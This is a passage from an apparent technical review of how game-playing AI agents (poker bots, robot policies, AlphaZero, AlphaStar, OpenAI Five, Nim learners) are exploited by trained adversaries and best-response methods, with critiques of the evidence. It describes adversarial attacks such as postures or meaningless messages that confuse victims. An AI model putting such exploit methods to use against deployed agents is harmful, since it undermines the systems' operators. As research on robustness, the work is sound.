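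The three best programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were almost level. The winner of each match among them won by fewer than 24 mBB per hand. An mBB is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mBB per hand.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built local best response, an opponent for such programs that needs little computation. Its one advantage over a human player is access to the program's strategy, which gives the probability of each action with each possible hand. There are 1,326 two-card hands, and at the deal local best response treats all those that its own cards do not rule out as equally likely. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would have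 acted that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. These probabilities are exact because it has the full strategy.

Local best response then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, and $w$ the chance of winning if both players see all the cards. A raise of $b$ chips makes the program fold with probability $f$, and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. The two kinds of action are worth

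$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c, \qquad U(b) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big].$$

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and local best response has nothing to call and a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 40 chips. If it bets 100, the program folds half its hands, and local best response has a 30% chance of winning against the rest, so the bet is worth $50 + 0.5(0.3 \times 200 - 0.7 \times 100) = 45$ chips. Local best response therefore bets. It folds when every other action has a negative value.

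Local best response looks only one step ahead, which is a crude way to play poker. With 200 big blinds per player, the best strategy against a program that always calls is to wait until all the cards are on the table and then bet everything whenever winning is more likely than losing. This gains about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response gains only 34, because it bets everything as soon as its chances of winning pass 50%, even though later cards may lower them. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call during the first two rounds, it gained 49.

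Local best response plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs: two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, plus Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also tested a large program that kept full information about the cards but used very few bet sizes. The table shows the average winnings of local best response in mBB per hand.

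| Actions allowed to local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also a pot-sized bet or all chips, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

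Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5% confidence that each competition program is exploitable for more than 3,180 milli-big-blinds (mBB) per hand. That is over four times what a player loses by folding every hand and more than a hundred times the margins in the competition.

A failed attack on the full-card program was misleading. Local best response lost 536 mBB per hand when using the program's own bet sizes, although an exact calculation within those sizes showed that the program was exploitable for 90 mBB per hand. With other bet sizes, the same method won 2,403, and a handful of unfamiliar sizes was enough to win 1,849. The program had no stored replies to such bets, so it treated them as the nearest sizes for which it did.

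Grouping similar hands together caused most of the Hyperborean programs' losses. Local best response won more than 4,700 from each of them using only bets included in their reduced games, so the programs had a stored reply to every bet it made.

Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their tests, even though Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. The winner of a match need not be the harder program to exploit. But their figures, 3,302 for Act1 and 4,020 for Slumbot, are lower bounds, and a better opponent might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot. The comparison calls for caution because their result for the 2013 Hyperborean ranges from 619 to 5,062, depending on what they allowed their method to do.

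### Adversaries against simulated robots

Local best response depends on knowledge of poker. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning instead in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Their victims were simulated robots that earlier researchers had trained in pairs by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Murphy recommends this kind of training against stored past versions for robustness.

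Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained an adversary against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

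In one game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original training won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance without being touched.

The runner's network received information about the adversary's body as input, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the adversary made the runner lose. They made a "masked" runner, identical except that its input always showed the opponent in a typical starting position. The table gives the share of games the runner won.

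| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent made it much worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. An ideal reasoner could never do worse with extra information, because it could ignore that information. The runner's network had learned to react to the opponent's posture in ways that helped against the blockers it trained with, and the adversary had found postures that made the runner fall when it reacted this way.

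Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses. Opponents that moved at random or not at all must also have looked odd to the runner, yet they won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass*. The explanation is less clear for a football penalty game, where such opponents won 30% to 50%. Gleave and colleagues found that the activity inside the runner's network differed most from its activity in normal games when it faced the adversary, but random opponents made it differ almost as much.

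The attack did not always work. In a sumo match between humanoids, a player who falls loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse still against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions in the victim's input, 15 with a four-legged body compared with 24 with a humanoid one. That may be right, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and comparing two bodies can't separate the explanations.

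Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner then lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents into the retraining reduced this loss. In either case, a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the old one. The new adversaries had to win differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that larger-scale retraining might remove the attacks that work only by confusing the victim.

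These numbers give a lower bound on exploitability even though the value of this game is unknown. The adversary scores $0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$ against the runner, and the runner scores $0.53 - 0.47 = 0.06$ against the normal blocker. A best response to each robot scores at least as much. The exploitability of the original pair is the average of the two best-response scores, so it is at least $(0.72 + 0.06)/2 = 0.39$. Self-play had therefore not brought the two robots to a Nash equilibrium.

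These victims were far from superhuman, and a two-legged humanoid robot loses its balance easily. Wang and colleagues remark that in such environments an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A Go program doesn't have to stay balanced, and it searches ahead before it moves, so one might expect it to correct a poor initial judgment of the position.

### A learned best response to AlphaZero

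Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested this on a replica of AlphaZero. Like Gleave and colleagues, they hold the victim fixed and train a network to beat it, and like Lisý and Bowling, they use the victim's strategy to look ahead. The network trains as AlphaZero does, except that its search uses the victim's own policy to choose the victim's moves. In games with hidden cards, the search also samples the victim's hand from the exact probabilities, as local best response does.

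They first tested the method on opponents whose exploitability was known exactly. Against strategies that roughly approximated an equilibrium in small card games and in versions of the board game *Scotland Yard*, it gained between 95% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would gain. Against a no-limit poker player that ignored its cards and called or raised at random, it won 47.9 big blinds per hand, while local best response won at most 24.4.

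Against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, the learned response won 1,259 mBB per hand. That is more than the 522 and 763 that local best response won without restrictions, but less than the 4,020 that local best response won from the original Slumbot when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet. The learned response had come within 5% of the true exploitability in small games, but in this large game it found less than a third of a known weakness.

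Timbers and colleagues also measured how long it takes to find a weakness. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and the strategy from an equilibrium solver stopped after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01. Although the two are almost equally exploitable, the learner needed more training to exploit the solver's strategy, which is more complicated.

For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero. The original design teaches the value network to predict the final result of the game, while the other teaches it to predict its own estimate 25 steps later. The original won only 23.25% of its games against the other version, a deficit of 207 Elo points. Yet the learned response won about 40% of its games against the stronger version and only about 20% against the original. The researchers conclude that the weaker player was less exploitable,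 and that a developer who compared the two only by direct play would miss this.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A copy of the victim would win half its games against the victim, so an attacker that wins 20% or 40% does worse than the victim's own policy and doesn't show that either version is exploitable. At most, these results suggest that the original design was harder to learn against with the training Timbers and colleagues gave the attacker.

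Timbers and colleagues got much stronger results by changing the training schedule. A learner that starts against a full-strength victim loses nearly every game and learns little. They therefore started it against AlphaZero with one search simulation per move, then raised the number to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, reading the published curves, give 90% against the victim without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations.

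A 90% win rate for the attacker means the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8, and 65% means at least 0.3. Search helped, but the victim remained exploitable. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits this victim plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

The learner used the victim's policy network to predict the victim's moves, but the predictions were inexact because the real victim ran 800 search simulations before moving. Wang and colleagues point out that perfect prediction would multiply the computation needed for the attacker's search by the victim's search budget. Wrong predictions only weaken the attacker, so the lower bound still holds.

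The attack also took a lot of computation. Each experiment used about 128 specialised processors to play the games and four to train the network, though it ran for an eighth as many training steps as the original AlphaZero. With that much computation, a high win rate might partly reflect an attacker that had become good at Go. The later attack on KataGo is clearer evidence of a blind spot because its adversary beat a much stronger victim while losing to amateurs.

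### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often report a trained best response alongside win rates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a self-play agent for Liar's Poker, a game of bidding and bluffing. Trained opponents earned about 1.0 per round against Solly after 10,000 training steps, and still earned about 0.25 against much later checkpoints. An opponent that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Solly probably did become harder to exploit, but the drop could also mean that the same learning method struggles more against a better player.

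Training several attackers is one way to guard against a weak one. For a game with thousands of agents, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training three attackers by different methods, each on 50,000 games, and keeping the best result. The paper still calls its estimate a lower bound.

Another way is to test the attacker on known weaknesses first. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of learning in company takeover auctions, does this in an auction small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. It mixes an equilibrium strategy with increasing amounts of random bidding and checks whether the trained attacker's estimates match the exact exploitability of each mixture. Estimates below about 0.01 are too noisy to tell from zero. In the auction that is too large for exact calculation, the attacker gained 0.000, which the paper attributes to exploitability below 0.01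 rather than to a weak attacker.

That inference is weaker than it sounds. Random bidding spreads mistakes over the whole game, so an attacker easily comes across them, but a blind spot occupies a small part of the game that a learner may never reach. Calibrating an attacker against random bidding therefore does not show that it would find a blind spot. Timbers and colleagues also calibrated their method, and it still missed most of what local best response won from Slumbot.

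Exploitability can be computed exactly only when the game is small or has a special structure. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact best responses for its games with hidden information, on the grounds that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. For large games, a certified upper bound on exploitability would have to cover every possible opponent, including those nobody has thought of. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* leaves such a bound for its large auction as an open problem. No one has such a bound for a strong Go program either, beyond the trivial one that it could lose every game.

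## StarCraft II and Dota 2: strategies that cycle and are forgotten

Exposing a weakness in a frozen agent with a trained attacker doesn't explain how training produced the weakness. One possible cause is that an agent in self-play stops using some strategies and then forgets how to counter them. In 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI reported on this problem in video games with far richer strategies than rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2. Both programs beat professional players, and neither trained only against its current self.

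### How an agent loses its old answers

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Many types of unit counter one another, and DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) describes three that form a cycle. Void Rays beat Immortals because Void Rays fly and Immortals cannot fire at aircraft. Stalkers beat Void Rays because they can shoot upwards. Immortals beat Stalkers because they do extra damage to armoured units, which include Stalkers.

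Suppose an agent trains only against its latest self and currently builds Immortals. Training rewards whatever beats Immortals, so the agent switches to Void Rays, and its opponent switches too because it is the same network. Training then favors Stalkers, which beat Void Rays, and then Immortals again, which beat Stalkers.

The cycle so far is like rock-paper-scissors, but a neural network can also forget. While every game features Stalkers, the agent never has to defend against Void Rays, so further training can overwrite that skill without hurting its results in training. It keeps improving against its current self while getting worse against an earlier version. A human expert remembers all three replies and scouts to find out which one to use.

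A dropped strategy is also hard to rediscover. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it wins less often, so training discourages aircraft. To learn their value, it would have to find by chance a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, with about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each.

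### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind used human games to keep its agents' strategies varied. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This policy alone ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then penalized the agents whenever their action probabilities moved away from that policy's. In some games, the main agents also received extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game.

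The reinforcement learning took place in a league of twelve agents, all starting from the imitation policy. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to the league, which held almost 900 players after 44 days. The agents were of three kinds, and each kind trained against different opponents.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
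| Main agent | 3, one for each of the game's three races | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, chosen by difficulty; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat, and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents | When it beats all three in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, chosen by difficulty | When it beats all of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |

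If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, it spends the 15% of games reserved for them on self-play. Main agents never restart. A main exploiter returns to the imitation policy each time it adds a copy of itself to the league, and a league exploiter does so a quarter of the times it adds one. These restarts push the exploiters to look for new weaknesses.

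A main exploiter plays the same role as the adversaries in Gleave and colleagues' robot experiments, but during training. When it finds a way to beat the main agents, a frozen copy of it stays in the league, and the main agents have to keep beating that copy. The exploiter can be a poor player in general. DeepMind compares it to a friend who practises one strategy to show you your flaws.

The choice of past opponents by difficulty, which Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play, works as follows. If $x_B$ is the learning agent's win rate against past player $B$, the agent meets $B$ with probability

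$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p .$$

Suppose there are three past players, and the agent beats them in 95%, 70% and 30% of games. Ordinary fictitious self-play would play each in a third of the games. With $p = 2$, the shares become 0.4%, 15.5% and 84.1%, and a player that the agent always beats is never chosen. This weighting can fail when the opponents are too strong, since an agent that loses every game learns little. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league therefore uses $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents near the agent's level and gives 10%, 45% and 45% in the example.

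The weighting matters because a counter-strategy may be rare. If an agent trains against a uniform mixture of 900 players and always loses to one of them, it loses only about 0.1% of its games to that player and can ignore it. Concentrating on the hardest opponents shifts training from improving the average result towards improving the worst one. This is closer to reducing exploitability, although it only considers opponents in the league.

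### Ratings and worst results in the league experiments

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, using main agents only. The table shows each agent's Elo rating against a set of test agents, and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

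| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half plain self-play, half by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 rating points of the best mixture, so ratings alone would show almost no difference between them. Yet plain self-play typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. Fictitious self-play was much better at retaining its ability to beat earlier versions, but it learned slowly because it spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time. The mixture learned as fast as plain self-play and retained that ability as well as fictitious self-play.

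Adding main exploiters further raised the main agents' rating, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A second measure compares whole leagues by letting each choose its best mixture of players. The three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62% on it, in the same order. This measure comes closer to testing exploitability than a rating does, because a league scores badly if its rivals have a strategy it can't counter.

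But human data mattered even more than exploiters. Without it, the agent reached a rating of 149. The imitation policy alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from that policy but could drift freely from it reached only 1,020. Penalizing drift raised the rating to 1,400, and adding human build orders raised it to 1,540. So the experiments don't show that a league could discover StarCraft's strategies by itself, and DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of that.

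Vinyals and colleagues checked the full league for cycling by calculating, at each point in training, the Nash equilibrium among all the players so far. Recent players had most of the weight in the equilibrium. If the agents had been cycling, old players would have kept regaining weight. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit, at least by exploiters of that kind.

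The final agents then played anonymously against people on the game's official server, 30 games with each race, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues say this test does not directly measure how the agents would do against an opponent who played them repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an early version, said he could still spot weaknesses. A 2023 follow-up, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports that exploiters given specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, so the original exploiters had probably missed some.

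### OpenAI Five and the 2019 Arena

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. OpenAI had already built a bot for a one-against-one version, and people at a tournament event played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, one successful trick was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers called creeps into a chase as soon as they appeared, until dozens were following the player. OpenAI attributed this to the bot's tendency to become confused in situations very different from those in training.

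OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained for 180 days spread over ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The games against older versions were meant to prevent what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against varied opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest version. Training also randomised the heroes (the characters that players control) and the items they bought. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which reduced the number of strategies it could meet.

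On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days in an event called the Arena, partly to find out whether the team program was as exploitable as its predecessor. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. That figure includes 3,140 games that humans abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Without them, the win rate was 99.0%.

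Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says one team won ten of them and three other teams each won three in a row. (These counts are slightly inconsistent, since 29 teams with those records would have at least 44 wins.) ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* says the team with ten straight wins used split-pushing throughout, attacking in several places at once and avoiding large fights.

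Ten wins in a row against a program that almost everyone else lost to are very unlikely to be luck. The team seems to have found a kind of play that OpenAI Five handled badly and could not adapt to, because its network no longer changed between games. The team may simply have been excellent, but that seems less likely because the world champions had lost both their games against the program a few days earlier. The 99.4% win rate is an average over all opponents, so one such team barely affects it.

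### Overfitting to a training partner

Forgetting means losing to opponents the agent once knew how to beat. Overfitting to one opponent, which Murphy warns about, is a separate problem. Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind measured this overfitting in 2017 in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

Lanctot and colleagues used small grid games in which each player sees only part of the board. In one of them, Laser Tag, players score by hitting each other with a beam. The two players had separate networks, and each treated the other as part of its environment. The researchers ran the same training five times from different random starting points, which gave five pairs of players. They then paired each run's first player with each run's second player and recorded the combined reward. If the players had learned the game in general, they should do about as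 well with a player from another run as with their own training partner.

The measure of joint-policy correlation is the proportional loss in reward when agents play with strangers instead of their original partners, $(\bar D - \bar O)/\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the average reward with the original partner and $\bar O$ is the average with strangers. On the simplest Laser Tag map, independently trained players averaged 30.44 with their partners and 20.03 with strangers, a loss of 34%, although the strangers had trained in the same way. The loss was 63% on a second map and 72% on a third. In two other games, where players had little need to react to each other, the loss was at most about 2%.

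Lanctot and colleagues proposed a cure called policy-space response oracles, which generalises fictitious play. The program keeps a growing set of policies and a table of their results against each other. In each round it uses the table to choose a mixture of the existing policies, then trains a new policy as an approximate best response to that mixture. A version that trains several levels of policies at the same time gave these results:

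| Map and method | Reward with own partner | Reward with strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest map, independent training | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Simplest map, mixture of policies | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Third map, independent training | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Third map, mixture of policies | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |

Training against a mixture slightly lowered the agent's reward with its original partner but raised its reward with strangers by much more. The experiment doesn't measure exploitability, because the strangers weren't trying to exploit anyone and the game isn't zero-sum (a tagged player loses no points in this version). But it isolates a problem that self-play should share, since a self-play agent trains only with a copy of itself.

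### Does a larger population help?

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against more opponents makes an agent harder to attack. They made Laser Tag zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player. The agent they wanted to protect trained in turn with a population of opponents that had the same design but different random starting parameters. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it, as in the robot experiments.

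Ordinary self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and on average an adversary needed fewer than 15 million to outperform them. Training against larger populations of 20 to 80 opponents generally raised that number, though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play. But each opponent trained for as long as the protected agent, so the defender used 81 times the computation to roughly double the attacker's training.

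Adversaries that kept training, for up to 50 million steps, eventually outperformed the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because its training was unstable. Depending on their random start, some self-play agents were robust and others were easy to beat.

The results were different in the second game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary until they let the players send each other meaningless messages. A sensible player would ignore the messages, but adversaries learned to confuse their victims with them. Training victims against just two opponents was enough to weaken the attack, and training against 16 did no better. An adversary that trained for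 twice as long as its victim still had a slight advantage.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that how large a population an agent needs depends on the number of distinct high-level strategies in the game, not on the size of its state. Simple Push has only a handful. Their suggestion fits the AlphaStar results, but two toy games and one method of attack are too little evidence to extrapolate from with confidence. Different random starts may also produce much the same strategies, since the members of their population had no explicit incentive to differ, as AlphaStar's exploiters did from the main agents.

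### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

David Balduzzi and colleagues gave a mathematical account of when self-play makes progress in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). Let $\phi(v, w)$ be the average result of agent $v$ against agent $w$, so that $\phi(w, v) = -\phi(v, w)$. They prove that any such game splits into two parts:

$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}} .$$

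Here $f(v)$ is the average result of $v$ against all agents and serves as a skill rating. The cyclic part $c$ is what the ratings don't explain, and for each agent it averages to zero over all opponents.

Take three agents with these results:

| | against A | against B | against C | Average $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

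The ratings predict that A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1 and A beats C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions leaves a ring in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. This ring accounts for most of the results among the three.

In a game with no cyclic part, an agent that learns to beat its current self must have raised $f$, so it does better against everybody and plain self-play improves steadily. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's average result is zero, and a gain against one opponent means a loss against others. Most games are a mixture, so an agent's win over its predecessor may be progress, movement around a cycle, or both. Balduzzi and colleagues propose training a population of agents and measuring the population as a whole. The AlphaStar paper uses their measure to compare leagues.

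The split depends on which agents are included in the average. An ordinary agent's $f$, like its Elo rating, hardly changes when one specialised adversary joins a large pool, so its losses to that adversary fall almost entirely in the cyclic part.

### The "spinning top" claim and KataGo

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, proposes that a game's strategies form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling at each skill level. The shape is wide in the middle, where players have many styles that counter one another. It narrows towards perfect play, which offers some reassurance about strong agents. The bottom is narrow too, because losing as reliably as possible also takes precise play.

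The paper supports this in two ways, the first of which is a proof that cycles are unavoidable at lower skill levels. In a long game, a strategy can signal an identifying number through its early moves, read the opponent's number, and then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that Go contains a cycle at least $2^{1000}$ strategies long. These strategies lose some games on purpose, so the proof gives little evidence about agents that always try to win.

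The other is a measurement. The researchers generated many strategies for each game, mostly by running search programs with different depths and random seeds, and played them against one another. They calculated the Nash equilibrium of the table of results, removed the strategies in it as the first layer, solved the remaining table for the next layer, and so on. The number of strategies in each layer is the width of the spinning top at that level. In most of the games the layers widened and then narrowed. But the Go boards were only three by three and four by four points, and for StarCraft the strategies were those of the AlphaStar league.

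This procedure counts cycles only among the sampled strategies, so its result depends on the sample. Among the AlphaStar league's agents for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 200 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved only main agents, and about 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter. They counted a cycle only if each agent in it beat the next in at least 70% of games. A sample of only the main agents would therefore make the game look nearly transitive. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, an analysis of 888 agents from the league, likewise finds that the specialised exploiters form a separate group.

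The superhuman program KataGo beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary of Wang and colleagues, and that adversary beats KataGo. This cycle conflicts with a simple reading of the spinning top, in which cycles stay within one level of skill and an agent near the tip has left them behind and loses only to stronger players. A sample of ordinary search programs would not have contained the adversary, because nobody would produce it without training against KataGo.

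The mathematics behind the claim still holds, because it concerns play close to perfect, and KataGo may be far from that. A player that makes no mistakes in Go has no counter. But the claim then no longer reassures us that an agent as strong as KataGo lacks one, because the only evidence that KataGo played close to perfectly was that it beat every ordinary opponent.

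## Nim: a winning rule that self-play fails to teach

Unlike Go, Nim has a known perfect strategy that fits in a few lines, so researchers can check every move a trained agent makes and count its mistakes exactly. Agents trained with AlphaZero's method make surprisingly many mistakes, even on boards that an ordinary computer can solve completely.

### The winning rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position. Chess is not impartial, because each player moves only their own pieces.

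Charles Bouton published the perfect strategy in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. If any column is odd, the player to move can win by making all the columns even. Take heaps of 1, 4 and 6:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
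| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column total | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 1 (odd) |

With heaps of 1, 4 and 6, the player to move can win only by flipping the last two binary digits of one heap's size. This would turn 1 into 2 or 4 into 7, which are illegal because heaps can't grow, but it turns 6 into 5. Taking one counter from the heap of 6 is therefore the only winning move of the eleven available. If the opponent then removes the whole heap of 5, the winning reply is to cut the 4 down to 1. The opponent has to take one of the last two counters, and the player takes the other and wins.

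The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, so when every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd. The other player can then make every column even again by choosing a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns, which makes the heap smaller. An empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps leaving even columns takes the last counter.

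### Why a network finds the rule hard

Whether a number of ones is odd or even is its parity. Suppose that each heap holds one counter or none, so that the player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. If someone covers a single heap that is equally likely to be full or empty, the rest of the board gives no clue about who is winning. Chess and Go are more forgiving. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, point out that a partly covered position in those games usually still hints at the right evaluation. (Counting the liberties of a long group in Go also means combining distant points, though a small miscount there is often harmless.)

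This matters because networks learn in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error a little. A network that has learned to combine nine of ten heaps still does no better than random guessing, so training does not reward its partial progress.

Self-play makes matters worse because the value network's labels are game results. When both copies play badly, a player often loses from a winning position, which is then labeled a loss. The labels become reliable only once the agent plays well, but the agent needs reliable labels to learn to play well. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels leaves a network guessing the parity of even moderately long strings.

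### What the agents learned

Zhou and Riis wrote their own AlphaZero-style program to compare its networks with the rule throughout training. The policy and value networks shared a small long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which reads its input one item at a time and carries information forward. An LSTM can in principle compute parity perfectly by flipping one stored bit each time it reads a 1. Adding more layers made training unstable.

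They used heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a heap of 11 and another of 13.

| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Elo rating against earlier versions | Rose quickly | Rose more slowly | Flat after about 420 iterations |
| Policy network's top move | Clearly better than random | Smaller lead over random | About as good as random |
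| Value network's accuracy | About 90% | Over 60% | About 50% |

Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are losing for the player to move, so a network that always answered "winning" would score 90%, the same as the trained value network. The same constant answer would score 92.5% on all the six-heap positions and 93.6% on all the seven-heap positions. The 50% that Zhou and Riis treat as the score for guessing is therefore too low a baseline for the value network, and the value figures are not evidence that any of the networks learned the rule. The policy figures are better evidence, because an agent can't find the winning move by always giving one answer.

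The training losses kept falling on all three boards. The networks were learning to match the search results and game outcomes they were given, but these were often wrong. The ratings also rose on the smaller boards, even though many moves were still wrong.

Search sometimes corrected the networks' errors. From heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 10. The policy network ranked four losing moves above it, but the search gave the winning move 54% of its visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after about four million.

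The agent failed from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. The value network correctly rated that move as terrible, but the search did not settle on the right one. Judging by Zhou and Riis's visit shares, the search tried the winning move once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. The whole game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that checked them all would have found the move almost at once.

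In the seven-heap starting position, the policy network rated all 49 moves about equally, and the value network rated every resulting position as close to even. The rule gives three winning moves: taking three from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11, or eleven from the heap of 13. (Zhou and Riis list the move from the heap of 9 as taking seven, which looks like a mistake.) After about four million simulations, the other two winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% each would get if visits were spread evenly. Anyone who knew the rule would beat this agent in almost every game.

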